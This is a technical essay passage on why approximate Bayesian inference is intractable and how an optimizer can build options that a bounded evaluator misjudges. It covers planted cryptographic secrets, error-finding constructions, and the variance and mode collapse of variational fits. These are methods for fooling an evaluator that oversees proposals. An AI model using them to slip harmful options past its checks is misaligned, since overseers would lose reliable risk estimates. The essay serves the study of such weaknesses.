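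The difficulty comes from nodes that their parents almost completely determine. For the "and" and "or" nodes in Cooper's network, for example, the lowest probability is zero, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that these results point to "determinism being the enemy". Low probabilities alone don't make the ratio large. If a part's chance of failure ranges from one in a million to two in a million, depending on its parents, the ratio is only 2.

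The limit on evidence nodes is also necessary. Dagum and Luby proved that for any B above 1, guaranteeing an absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard if the number of observations can grow. Cooper's network for a formula with 50 variables shows why. Instead of observing Y, we can attach 100 weak sensors to it, each twice as likely to light up when Y is true as when it is false. If all 100 light up, they multiply the odds of Y by 2¹⁰⁰. The prior odds against Y are at most about 2⁵⁰ if the formula has any solution, so Y is then almost certainly true. The sensors have the same effect as the single decisive observation in the 1993 proof, although none of them has an extreme probability table. Anyone who can supply an evaluator with unlimited weak evidence can therefore recreate the hard case.

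An earlier MCMC algorithm by Dagum and Chavez, which changes one variable at a time, needs no limit on the number of observations. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the network's dependence value, which is the product of a ratio like the one above over all unobserved nodes. Extra observations can lower the dependence value and speed the algorithm up, whereas they slow rejection sampling down. But the product grows quickly as the ratios rise above 1. For 100 nodes with a ratio of 1.01 each, the dependence value is about 2.7 and its fourth power is about 53. At a ratio of 1.1, the fourth power is about 4 × 10¹⁶. The polynomial guarantee is therefore mainly useful for networks whose variables depend on each other very weakly overall.

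Kwisthout stresses that these conditions are quite different from those that make exact inference fast. Exact inference needs low treewidth and few values per variable, but it can handle deterministic tables. Sampling can handle high treewidth if the probabilities are mild enough. A designer who cannot meet one set of conditions may still meet the other.

Finding the most probable state doesn't become easier in the same way. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that both finding and approximating this state remain NP-hard when every probability stays within fixed bounds. "Approximating" can mean several things, such as finding a state that is nearly as probable as the best one, or one that agrees with the best on most variables. Kwisthout considered four such kinds of approximation in *Tree-Width and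 the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* and argued that all of them are intractable in general.

### Counting with a SAT solver

Approximate inference is hard, but there is good reason to think it is easier than exact inference. The evidence comes from oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question of a given type in one step. With an NP oracle, a randomized algorithm can estimate the number of solutions to a formula in polynomial time, to within any chosen relative error. *Approximate Model Counting*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, traces the method to Stockmeyer's 1983 work, which Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani extended in 1986. Complexity theorists do not expect an NP oracle to be enough for exact counting, because if it were, the polynomial hierarchy, the family of classes introduced in the previous section, would collapse.

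The algorithm shrinks the set of solutions until it is small enough to count directly. It picks a random subset of the variables and flips a coin to decide whether an even or odd number of them must be true. Each such requirement should rule out about half the remaining solutions. If a formula has a million solutions, about 30 should be left after 15 requirements, and the oracle can find them one by one. If it finds 30, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁵, or about 983,000. Repeating this with new random requirements and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

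Real programs use a SAT solver in place of the oracle. Chakraborty and colleagues report that by 2019 the best of these programs could handle some formulas with half a million variables in under two hours on one computer, and guarantee an answer within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 99% confidence.

An evaluator needs the ratio of two such estimates, one for the evidence together with the outcome and one for the evidence alone. If each is within a factor of 1.8, the posterior is within a factor of 3.24. For the alarm, that allows a posterior anywhere from 4.7% to 50%, a range that includes the 9.1% at which running at full load breaks even. Settling the decision would require each estimate to be within a factor of about 1.3, which takes more computation.

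*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that counting a formula's solutions to within a small absolute error can be as hard as counting them exactly. The proof joins two separate copies of a formula, so that N solutions become N². If N is 1,000, the combined formula has 1,000,000 solutions, and the nearest other squares are 998,001 and 1,002,001. An estimate within 500 of the true count is therefore enough to recover N exactly. The paper also shows that an NP oracle is not enough to decide whether a count is above or below an exact threshold, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. But if the algorithm only has to distinguish counts of at least c from counts below a quarter of c, and may answer either way in between, a few calls to the oracle are enough. An evaluator that is free to reject borderline options could use this kind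 of test.

These results also correct Huggins's statement that Roth proved relative approximation to be #P-complete. If it were, approximate counting with an NP oracle could solve every problem in #P, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Relative approximation is NP-hard but probably easier than exact counting.

A SAT solver can take exponential time on a hard formula, so a counter built on one can still fail to finish. For an evaluator under pressure from an optimizer, running out of time is better than returning a wrong number, because the evaluator can refuse any option whose calculation doesn't finish. However, it may refuse many good options too.

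### Bayesian models of the mind

Cognitive scientists have also disputed whether approximation makes Bayesian inference feasible. Many model perception, language learning and decision-making as Bayesian inference. Critics objected that brains cannot solve NP-hard problems in realistic time. Proponents, including Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille, and later Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, answered that inexact algorithms can approximate the calculations efficiently.

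In 2011, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that using quick, inexact methods is not enough to make a general Bayesian model tractable, though they accept that brains probably use such methods. Their main example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

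Modellers' sampling algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that this is because the tests don't match the model. The model covers every possible input, but the algorithms do well only on a subset for which the problem is tractable. They recommend identifying this subset and making it part of the theory, for example by proposing that people's knowledge in some domain forms a network of low treewidth. Exact inference would then be tractable too, so the tractability that modellers had credited to approximation would come from the restriction on inputs.

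One could also answer that the hardness theorems apply only to algorithms with guaranteed accuracy and that brains offer no such guarantee, but this reply weakens the Bayesian model. People certainly make mistakes in reasoning about probability, but if nothing limits how far their judgments can be from the exact posterior, the posterior no longer predicts those judgments. Modellers would need evidence that the errors are small on the problems people actually face, which again means describing those problems.

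The same argument applies to artificial evaluators, except that a designer can enforce the restriction. If an evaluator is accurate only on networks with low treewidth or without extreme probabilities, its designer can check each network and reject those that don't qualify.

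## How an optimizer can construct inputs that defeat a given algorithm

Dagum and Luby proved that, unless P = NP, every fast algorithm for approximate inference makes a large error on some belief network. Their proof does not show how to find that network, and an optimizer, like the algorithm, has limited computing power. The hard inputs might therefore exist without anyone ever coming across them.

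*Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) retells a story that Russell Impagliazzo used in 1995 to explore this possibility. After the young Gauss solves a problem that his teacher, Professor Grouse, set for the class, Grouse becomes obsessed with finding one that Gauss can't solve. In an imaginary world that Impagliazzo called Heuristica, such problems exist, but Grouse can't find them efficiently.

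In Heuristica, some fast algorithm does well on the problems from any one efficient generating method, but Gauss may have to switch algorithms whenever Grouse switches methods. The designer of an evaluator usually has to settle on an algorithm before the optimizer starts searching. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that errors can be found efficiently once the algorithm is fixed. Given the description of any fast algorithm that fails to solve SAT, the paper's procedure generates at most three formulas, and the algorithm errs on at least one of them.

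### Using an algorithm to find its own errors

Let B be a fast algorithm that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a formula has a solution, and is sometimes wrong. A wrong "yes" is hard to expose, because nobody knows a quick way to check that a formula has no solutions. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore built a search procedure, S, which uses B but answers "yes" only when it has found a solution:

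1. S asks B about the formula. If B answers "no", so does S.
2. If B answers "yes", S tries both values of the first variable and asks B about each of the two shorter formulas. It continues with one for which B answers "yes", and then does the same for the next variable.
3. If B answers "no" to both shorter formulas, its answers are inconsistent, because a formula with a solution must keep one under at least one of the two values. S stops and outputs all three formulas.
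4. If every variable has a value, S checks the assignment. If the assignment fails, B has answered "yes" to a formula that is plainly false, and S outputs that formula.

For example, suppose B answers "yes" to (x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃). Setting x₁ to false leaves the formula x₂, and setting it to true leaves x₃. If B answers "no" to both of these, its first answer was right and the other two were wrong. S cannot determine which answers are wrong, but it has three formulas and B's answer to at least one of them is wrong.

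S never answers "yes" wrongly, so its only mistakes are missing solvable formulas, meaning that it does not answer "yes" for them. If P ≠ NP, it misses some at infinitely many lengths. Given a missed formula of length n and one of its solutions, a computer can quickly confirm that S misses a solvable formula of that length by checking the solution and running S. The claim that such a formula exists is therefore an NP statement, and the Cook–Levin theorem translates it into a formula F that has a solution exactly when the claim is true. Any solution to F contains a formula that S misses.

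The optimizer runs S on F, for a length at which the claim is true. There are three possible outcomes:

- S finds an inconsistency and outputs up to three formulas, at least one of which B gets wrong.
- S answers "no". Then B answered "no" to F, which has a solution, so F is an error.
- S answers "yes" and finds a solution to F, which contains a missed formula, G. The optimizer now runs S on G. Since S does not answer "yes" to G, it must either find an inconsistency or answer "no", in which case B is wrong about G.

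If B answers "no" to everything, it is wrong about F. If B is good enough at SAT to help solve F, the optimizer can use B's answers to find G.

If B is deterministic, an optimizer that submits one of the three formulas at random has at least a one-in-three chance of picking one that B gets wrong. If B is randomized, the optimizer uses B's majority answer over many runs. When that answer is wrong, B may err in only slightly more than half of the individual runs, so the chance of an error falls to about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, points out that their argument gives an error rate of 1/6 − ε for any ε > 0, although they claimed only 3%, and raises the rate to 1/3 − ε.

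The improvement comes from measuring how consistently B answers each formula. If B gives its majority answer to some formula in fewer than two thirds of the runs, the optimizer submits that formula, since B will be wrong about a third of the time or more whichever answer is correct. Otherwise, the optimizer favors the formulas on which B is less consistent. Suppose B gives its majority answer 75% of the time on one formula and always on the other two. If the optimizer chose each formula equally often and B's majority answer were wrong on the first, B would be wrong only 25% of the time. Choosing them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 guarantees an error rate of 37.5%, whichever of the three majority answers is wrong. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and Vereshchagin left open whether an optimizer can always force a rate that high.

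### Belief networks that defeat a given evaluator

Combining this result with Dagum and Luby's reduction gives belief networks on which a particular evaluator errs. Their reduction turns the evaluator into a SAT solver that, like S, never reports a solution that doesn't exist. Vereshchagin shows that the optimizer can produce a single formula with a solution that such a solver fails to find.

The reduction builds one belief network for each variable. When the reduction fails, the evaluator has given an impossible value a probability of at least 1/2 in at least one network. For each network, the optimizer can offer an option that gains 10 if the variable has the value the reduction chose and loses 5 otherwise. The evaluator accepts every option, although at least one is certain to lose 5. With 200 variables, there may be only one such option among the 200.

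This also falls well short of a practical attack for other reasons. The formula F describes B's computation step by step, so the optimizer needs B's program and can't rely on queries alone. It also needs more computing time than the evaluator. If B takes nᵃ steps on a formula of length n, the procedure of Gutfreund and colleagues takes up to about n raised to the power d × a², for some constant d. The procedure is guaranteed to work at infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily at all of them, and the lengths where it works could in principle all be larger than anyone will ever use. Vereshchagin removes this last limit, but only by assuming that every fast algorithm for SAT fails at all scales.

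The inputs may also look nothing like real options. If B takes n² steps, a claim about formulas of 1,000 symbols has to describe at least a million steps of B's computation. A purchasing department would probably notice that a bid containing such a claim was unusual.

Keeping the program secret would block this construction, but Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a single source of formulas that can be built without knowing the algorithm. Every polynomial-time algorithm makes errors on formulas from this source at infinitely many formula lengths, and the error rate need fall only very slowly as the formulas grow. Generating the formulas takes slightly more than polynomial time, so secrecy is less useful against an optimizer with much more computing power than the evaluator.

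### Secrets with known answers

An optimizer can avoid searching for errors by choosing an answer first and building a hard question from it. This requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate because multiplication is fast, but recovering the primes from the product seems to take far longer. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines a function as T-secure if no circuit of size up to T has a probability above 1/T of finding an input that produces a given output.

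Pass and Venkitasubramaniam explain that one-way functions exist exactly when someone can efficiently generate hard problems together with their solutions. Given a one-way function f, one can pick a random s, publish f(s) as the problem and keep s as the solution. Conversely, a program that generates such problems is a one-way function from its coin flips to the problem it outputs, because anyone who could reverse it could recover the coin flips, rerun the program and read off the solution.

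An optimizer can attack an evaluator using a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that sends each n-bit string to a different n-bit string. The optimizer picks a secret string s, reveals f(s), and designs the option so that harm depends on a hard-core bit of s. This bit is easy to compute from s, but no efficient algorithm can predict it from f(s) noticeably better than a coin flip. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 how to get such a bit from any one-way permutation. In their construction, the optimizer also publishes a random list of positions, and the bit is 1 if s has an odd number of ones in those positions.

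An ordinary belief network can represent this construction. The bits of the secret are fair coins, deterministic nodes compute f and the hard-core bit, and the evidence is the output of f. Only one secret fits that output, so the exact posterior probability of harm is either 0 or 1, but an efficient evaluator can do no better than assign a probability of about 1/2. If the option gains 10 without harm and loses 8 with it, the evaluator scores it at about +1. An optimizer that picks a secret whose hard-core bit is 1 therefore creates an option that is certain to lose 8 but still gets a positive score.

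An optimizer can also defeat an evaluator that avoids any option with a substantial chance of harm. Suppose ten separate secrets each have a hard-core bit, and harm occurs only if all ten bits are 1. For random secrets, this happens once in 1,024 cases, so an option worth 10 without harm and −1,000 with harm scores about +9. The optimizer picks ten secrets whose bits are all 1, which makes the exact value −1,000. No efficient evaluator can score these options noticeably differently from ones with random secrets, because the difference would help it guess hard-core bits. It therefore has to accept nearly all options of both kinds or refuse nearly all of them.

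The estimate of 1 in 1,024 is well calibrated for random secrets. It fails here because the optimizer chose the secrets, as with the selected machine in the alarm example.

Planting a secret is easier than the procedure of Gutfreund and colleagues because it doesn't require the evaluator's program and the same options work against every efficient evaluator. But it relies on the existence of one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It isn't known whether one-way functions must exist if some NP problems are hard on average, and Pass and Venkitasubramaniam describe this as arguably the most important open problem in the foundations of cryptography.

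### Diffusion models as priors

The same difficulty can arise when the prior is a neural network. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from data and produces a new sample by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Engineers also use diffusion models as priors when, for example, they want to sample from the posterior over images that could have produced an incomplete MRI scan.

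*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that if one-way functions exist, a diffusion model can represent and sample some distributions in polynomial time even though no polynomial-time algorithm can sample from their posteriors. The posteriors in the proof are conditioned on a noisy linear measurement, as in many imaging problems. The result holds even if the sampler is allowed to be slightly inaccurate and to fail on a tenth of measurements.

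Gupta and colleagues started with the distribution of pairs (s, f(s)) for a random s. Sampling a pair is easy, but sampling from the posterior given f(s) requires finding s. This distribution isn't quite enough, because a diffusion model has to work at every noise level, and at intermediate levels so many pairs could explain a noisy point that a network may be unable to denoise it. They therefore encoded the bits of f(s) differently. Each bit becomes a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to evenly spaced points, and the bit determines whether the points are shifted by half the distance between them. Heavy noise blurs the points into an ordinary bell curve, so the network can ignore the bits. When the noise is light, the network can read s from the other coordinates and compute f(s).

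Rejection sampling still works, but it takes time exponential in the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues showed that this is close to the best possible if some one-way function takes exponential time to reverse. OpenAI's SAT algorithm of October 2026 rules out functions with linear-size circuits, because reversing a function amounts to solving a formula about as large as its circuit. Functions with larger circuits might still qualify.

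*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proves without cryptography that a single measurement can make sampling intractable, assuming only that NP is not contained in BPP. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 5, 6 and 8, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. The prior assigns each number to a group by a fair coin flip, and the evidence is that the difference between the sums is almost exactly zero. If an equal split exists, a posterior sample will be an equal split with over 99% probability. The proof needs numbers with many digits, because a simple table method can solve the problem quickly when the numbers are small.

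An algorithm with full access to a model may still be unable to sample from it efficiently, even when there is no evidence to condition on. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) uses digital signature schemes to construct Ising models, which are networks of two-valued variables that interact in pairs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can generate new typical samples from these models, even given the parameters and many existing samples.

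These theorems use contrived priors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that approximate posterior samplers get decent results in everyday use, and conclude that any theory of why they work must make assumptions about the data. In one such theory, *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) proved that sampling takes polynomial time if the algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the answer and the distribution has a single smooth peak around it. In a simplified version of the hard example, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 is enough to identify the secret. They suggest that the hardness may lie only in finding the right region of an enormous space.

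Other researchers have made the problem tractable by changing its goal. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method whose samples come close to the posterior of a slightly blurred prior. The samples are also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. But Fisher divergence is insensitive to how probability is divided among separate peaks. If one peak contains the harmless explanations and another the harmful ones, an evaluator most needs to know their relative weight, which only the guarantee for the blurred prior constrains.

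Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, showed that moving each prior sample a short distance toward the evidence handles the single-measurement case efficiently. This may produce good images, but the result is not the Bayesian posterior, which reweights the samples without moving them. Their analysis also assumes a perfectly trained model, and they say the effect of training errors is largely an open question.

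### Classifiers that fail when one bit changes

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable to such changes: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. They proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task for which finding a robust classifier takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data, as most learning algorithms do.

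*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added the possibility that a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. The classifier's task is to tell truly random strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. With 100-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A classifier with unlimited time could compare a string with every output the generator can produce, and would be right more than 99% of the time even if an attacker changed any ten bits. No efficient classifier does much better than chance, even without an attacker.

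In that task the efficient classifier is visibly useless, so nobody would rely on it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, constructed a task in which an efficient classifier looks perfect. Let g be a yes-or-no function that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance. Each example in class 0 is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of x and g(x), and each example in class 1 is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of g(x). The encoding is an error-correcting code, so the encoded values can still be recovered after a modest share of its bits are changed.

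A classifier that reads only the first bit is right every time on ordinary examples, so its test results would not show the designer that it depends on a single bit. If an attacker erases that bit, a classifier must compute g(x) to find the label, and every efficient classifier drops to chance. A classifier with unlimited time could decode x, compute g(x) and remain accurate.

Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks in which a fast, robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. In these tasks, g depends on a secret key, and anyone with the key can classify quickly.

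They doubt that natural tasks are like this. They proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function and, if the task has certain further properties, a form of public-key encryption. It would be surprising if image recognition did that, so they suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably an efficient way to find it. They add that their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, which weakens the conclusion. The argument also concerns tasks that arise naturally, but an optimizer that designs its own options can build cryptography into those options.

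Computational limits also apply to attackers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem with a classifier that attackers can fool if they have unlimited computing power, but are much less likely to fool with realistic computing power.

### Refusing opaque evidence

One reply is that an evaluator doesn't have to score every option. If an option depends on the secret behind an encrypted string, the evaluator can refuse it, or require the secret and check it by applying the permutation.

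Refusing to label a tampered input can be easier than labeling it correctly. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) describes a learning task in which a classifier needs many parameters to give the right label despite any tampering. Against attackers with limited computing power, a smaller classifier is enough if it is allowed to report tampering instead of giving a label.

Refusing opaque options gives up substantial gains when honest options are opaque too. Compiled software, encrypted records and trade secrets all contain information that an evaluator can't reconstruct. Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 opaque options, of which 995 are honest and gain 10 each, and five are planted and lose 1,000 each. Accepting all of them gains 9,950 and loses 5,000, so refusing them forgoes a net gain of 4,950. Refusing them all becomes better once planted options exceed 10 in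 1,010, or just under 1%. An optimizer that can submit options freely can easily push the share above that, and if the evaluator then refuses them all, honest proposers lose 10 on every option.

The evaluator also has to recognize which options to refuse. An encrypted file may be easy to spot, but a network of "and", "or" and "not" nodes that computes a one-way function can look like any other logical network. A safer rule is to refuse every option whose posterior the evaluator can't bound tightly enough to decide. Since guaranteed approximation is intractable in general, this rule will also reject some harmless options that contain no secret. An opponent who can add evidence to a rival's option could get it rejected by making it too hard to evaluate. In some settings, such as emergency medicine, refusing to act can also cause harm.

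Asking the proposer for help avoids some of these problems. In Xun and colleagues' simplified example, a rough estimate of the secret makes an intractable problem easy, and a false estimate would not match the published output. That check works because only one secret fits the evidence. If a harmless and a harmful explanation both fit, a proposer can point to the harmless one without saying anything false, and an evaluator that searches only near that explanation will underestimate the risk.

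## Variational inference and the uncertainty it leaves out

Variational inference can capture one explanation of the evidence and leave out the rest, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. It approximates the posterior with the best-fitting member of a simple family of distributions. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, recommend it for large datasets and for quickly exploring many models, and recommend MCMC when precision is worth the extra computation. They note that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior. Because this error has a predictable direction, an optimizer can exploit it without any cryptography.

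### The evidence lower bound

Let x be the evidence, z the unobserved variables, p(z | x) the exact posterior and q(z) a candidate approximation. The usual measure of fit is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, written KL(q‖p), which is the average of log q(z) − log p(z | x) when z is drawn from q. Since p(z | x) = p(z, x) / p(x), this is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z, x)] + log p(x)

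where E_q means the average over q. The last term contains the probability of the evidence, which is the intractable sum over all states, but it doesn't depend on q. The other two terms, with their signs reversed, make up the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, x)] − E_q[log q(z)]

Therefore log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p). The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO from changing q reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x).

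In the alarm example, log p(x) is ln 0.0585, or −2.839. A q that gives the fault a probability of 5% has an ELBO of −2.893, so its KL divergence from the exact posterior is 0.054 nats. Maximizing the ELBO would raise that probability to the exact posterior value of 15.4%. In larger models, the family q is chosen from rarely contains the exact posterior, so some divergence remains, and the ELBO alone doesn't show how much. Even a divergence as small as 0.054 nats can matter, since it made an option worth −6.9 under the exact posterior score +4.5 under q.

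### Missing explanations

KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, where p is the posterior. When q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, the log ratio there is very large, and so is the divergence. But a region where the posterior has plenty of probability hardly affects the average if q leaves it out.

Suppose the posterior has two widely separated modes, or explanations, with probabilities w and 1 − w. If q fits the first perfectly and omits the second, its divergence is only −log w. That is 0.01 nats when the omitted explanation has a probability of 1%, and 0.69 nats when it has a probability of 50%. Now suppose the second explanation has a probability of 1%, and an option gains 10 under the first but loses 10,000 under the second. The option's expected value is about −90, but the evaluator, using q, scores it at +10.

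The most common variational family, called factorized or mean-field, treats the variables as independent. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved that the best factorized fit puts nearly all its probability on one of two explanations if they are far enough apart in at least two variables. For example, two variables might both be low under one explanation and both high under the other. If q gave each variable an even chance of being low or high, independence would put a quarter of the probability on low-high and another quarter on high-low, which are both very unlikely under the posterior. Putting nearly all the probability on one explanation gives a better fit. In the paper's example, the starting point of the fit determined which explanation that was. Because the theorem is about the best possible fit, a better algorithm for finding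 the fit would not avoid the problem.

The surviving explanation may not be the more probable one. For completely separated explanations, Sheng and colleagues give a formula that weighs each one's probability against how well a factorized distribution can fit it. Suppose the variables are independent under one explanation and Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 under the other. If the overlap is negligible, the fit keeps the first explanation whenever its probability is above about 30%. It could therefore discard the correlated explanation even if that explanation had a probability of 65%. An optimizer could benefit from making a harmful explanation harder to fit, so that the evaluator overlooks it.

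Dropping a mode is sometimes harmless. When a model sorts data into clusters, renumbering the clusters gives an equivalent mode, and Blei and colleagues point out that one of these modes is enough for finding the clusters or predicting new data.

### Two correlated variables

Variational inference can also go wrong when the posterior has a single peak. Suppose the posterior for the excess strain on two parts of a machine is Gaussian, and each strain has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The two strains are usually high or low together. A factorized q with variances of 1 would put too much probability on one being high while the other is low, so the best-fitting q has smaller variances. Each equals the variance that one strain would have if the other were known, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

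Suppose harm occurs when the sum of the variables exceeds 3. The exact variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so its standard deviation is 1.95 and the probability of harm is about 6.2%. Under the approximation, the variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.62, so the probability of harm is about 6 in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of about 100,000.

For the difference between the variables, the approximation instead overstates the variance. The exact variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, but the approximation again gives 0.38. The table compares two options that each gain 10 if no harm occurs and lose 1,000 if it does.

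| Harm occurs when | Exact probability | Approximate probability | Exact value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum exceeds 3 | 6.2% | 0.00006% | −52.5 | +10.0 |
| the difference exceeds 1.2 | 0.36% | 2.6% | +6.3 | −16.0 |

The evaluator accepts the bad option and rejects the good one. An optimizer can exploit this without any information about the correlation. If it ranks many options by score, those whose risk lies along the sum will tend to move toward the top, and those whose risk lies along the difference will move toward the bottom.

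### Other objectives and families

One alternative is to minimize the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), instead of the usual reverse KL, KL(q‖p). The forward KL averages over the posterior, so it heavily penalizes approximations that leave out parts of it. In the correlated example, it gives each variable the correct variance of 1. The sum then has a variance of 2 and the probability of harm is 1.7%, which is much closer to the exact figure but still less than a third of it. The variance of the difference is now ten times too large.

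No other objective can fix this, because a factorized approximation treats the two variables as independent. The sum and difference of independent variables have the same variance, but the exact variances here are 3.8 and 0.2. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) proved more generally that when the exact variables are correlated, a factorized approximation can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix), or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread.

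A Gaussian family that allows correlations would fit this example exactly. Minimizing KL(p‖q) over that family recovers the mean and covariance of any posterior for which they exist, but the resulting Gaussian can be misleading when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose 80% of the probability is in a peak at 0 and 20% in a peak at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The matching Gaussian assigns 25% probability to values between 1 and 2, where the posterior has almost none, so an optimizer would score well by proposing options that have high utility in that range. KL(p‖q) is also hard to minimize, because it requires averages over the posterior that the evaluator already couldn't compute.

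Richer families can represent more complicated shapes. Normalizing flows, for instance, pass simple random noise through a series of invertible neural-network layers. Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the axes before factorizing, which can capture two modes, but they leave a general remedy for more than two to future work. Richer families are usually harder to fit. Even with a factorized family, Blei and colleagues reached a different ELBO from each of ten random starting points when fitting one image-clustering model. A flow fitted with KL(q‖p) may be able to represent a second peak and still miss it, because a peak where samples from q never land has little effect on the objective.

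Loopy belief propagation avoids choosing a family of independent variables. It uses Pearl's message-passing algorithm, in which neighboring nodes exchange tables summarizing the evidence on each side. The algorithm gives exact posteriors on polytrees, but on a network with loops, evidence can travel around a loop and be counted again as if it were new, like the copied alarm. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Ajroud, Omri and colleagues, 2012) summarizes tests by Murphy, Weiss and Jordan in which the messages settled on most networks and the answers were then often good. On the QMR-DT medical diagnosis network, the beliefs oscillated between two states. Damping the updates reduced the oscillation, but in several cases the beliefs then settled on quite inaccurate values, leaving the evaluator without the oscillation as a sign that something was wrong.

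### When variational means are right

In the correlated example, the approximation gets both means exactly right, so it gives the correct score to any option whose payoff is a weighted sum of the two variables. Errors appear when the score also depends on the spread, as it does when harm begins at a threshold.

Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, showed that if the posterior is symmetric about a point and its log density is concave, fitting a symmetric family such as the Gaussians recovers the mean exactly, even if the family is factorized. In one logistic regression, the variational mean agreed with long MCMC runs when there were 0 or 128 observations, but not when there were four observations and the posterior was lopsided. With plenty of data, posteriors are often close to symmetric. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes*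 (2019) found that mean-field estimates are then essentially as accurate as maximum likelihood, although they understate the uncertainty. But Margossian and Saul observed approximate symmetry only for data that were not adversarial, so an evaluator can't assume it when an optimizer supplies some of the evidence.

*Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) replaces concavity with the weaker requirement of a single peak, and covers posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their variables. If the posterior's contours are ellipses, a Gaussian family that allows correlations also recovers the correlations exactly. But the variances can all be wrong by the same factor, which could be arbitrarily small or large.

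*Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) gives a general explanation. If the variational family respects a symmetry of the posterior and there is only one best fit, that fit must share the symmetry, so it correctly recovers any statistic the symmetry determines. The guarantee can fail when the best fit isn't unique. In one of the paper's examples, on a sphere, the best fits form a circle beyond a certain threshold, and none of them recovers the posterior's axis of symmetry. The theory also requires exact symmetry, and extending it to approximate symmetry remains an open problem.

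Without symmetry, the fitted mean can be badly wrong. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) gives a banana-shaped example in which x is a standard Gaussian and y is centered on −2x² with variance 1. The exact mean of y is −2 and its standard deviation is 3, but the factorized fit returns about −0.4 and 1. An option whose value is 1 + y has an expected value of −1, but the evaluator using this fit would score it at about +0.6.

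### Checking a fitted approximation

A good overall fit can hide large errors about particular options. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, showed that the entropy error per variable can approach zero as variables are added, while every variance remains too small by a constant factor. For 1,000 Gaussian variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the best factorized fit has a KL divergence of about 4 nats, or 0.004 per variable. Yet the fit gives each variable a tenth of its exact variance, and its variance for the sum is about 9,000 times too small.

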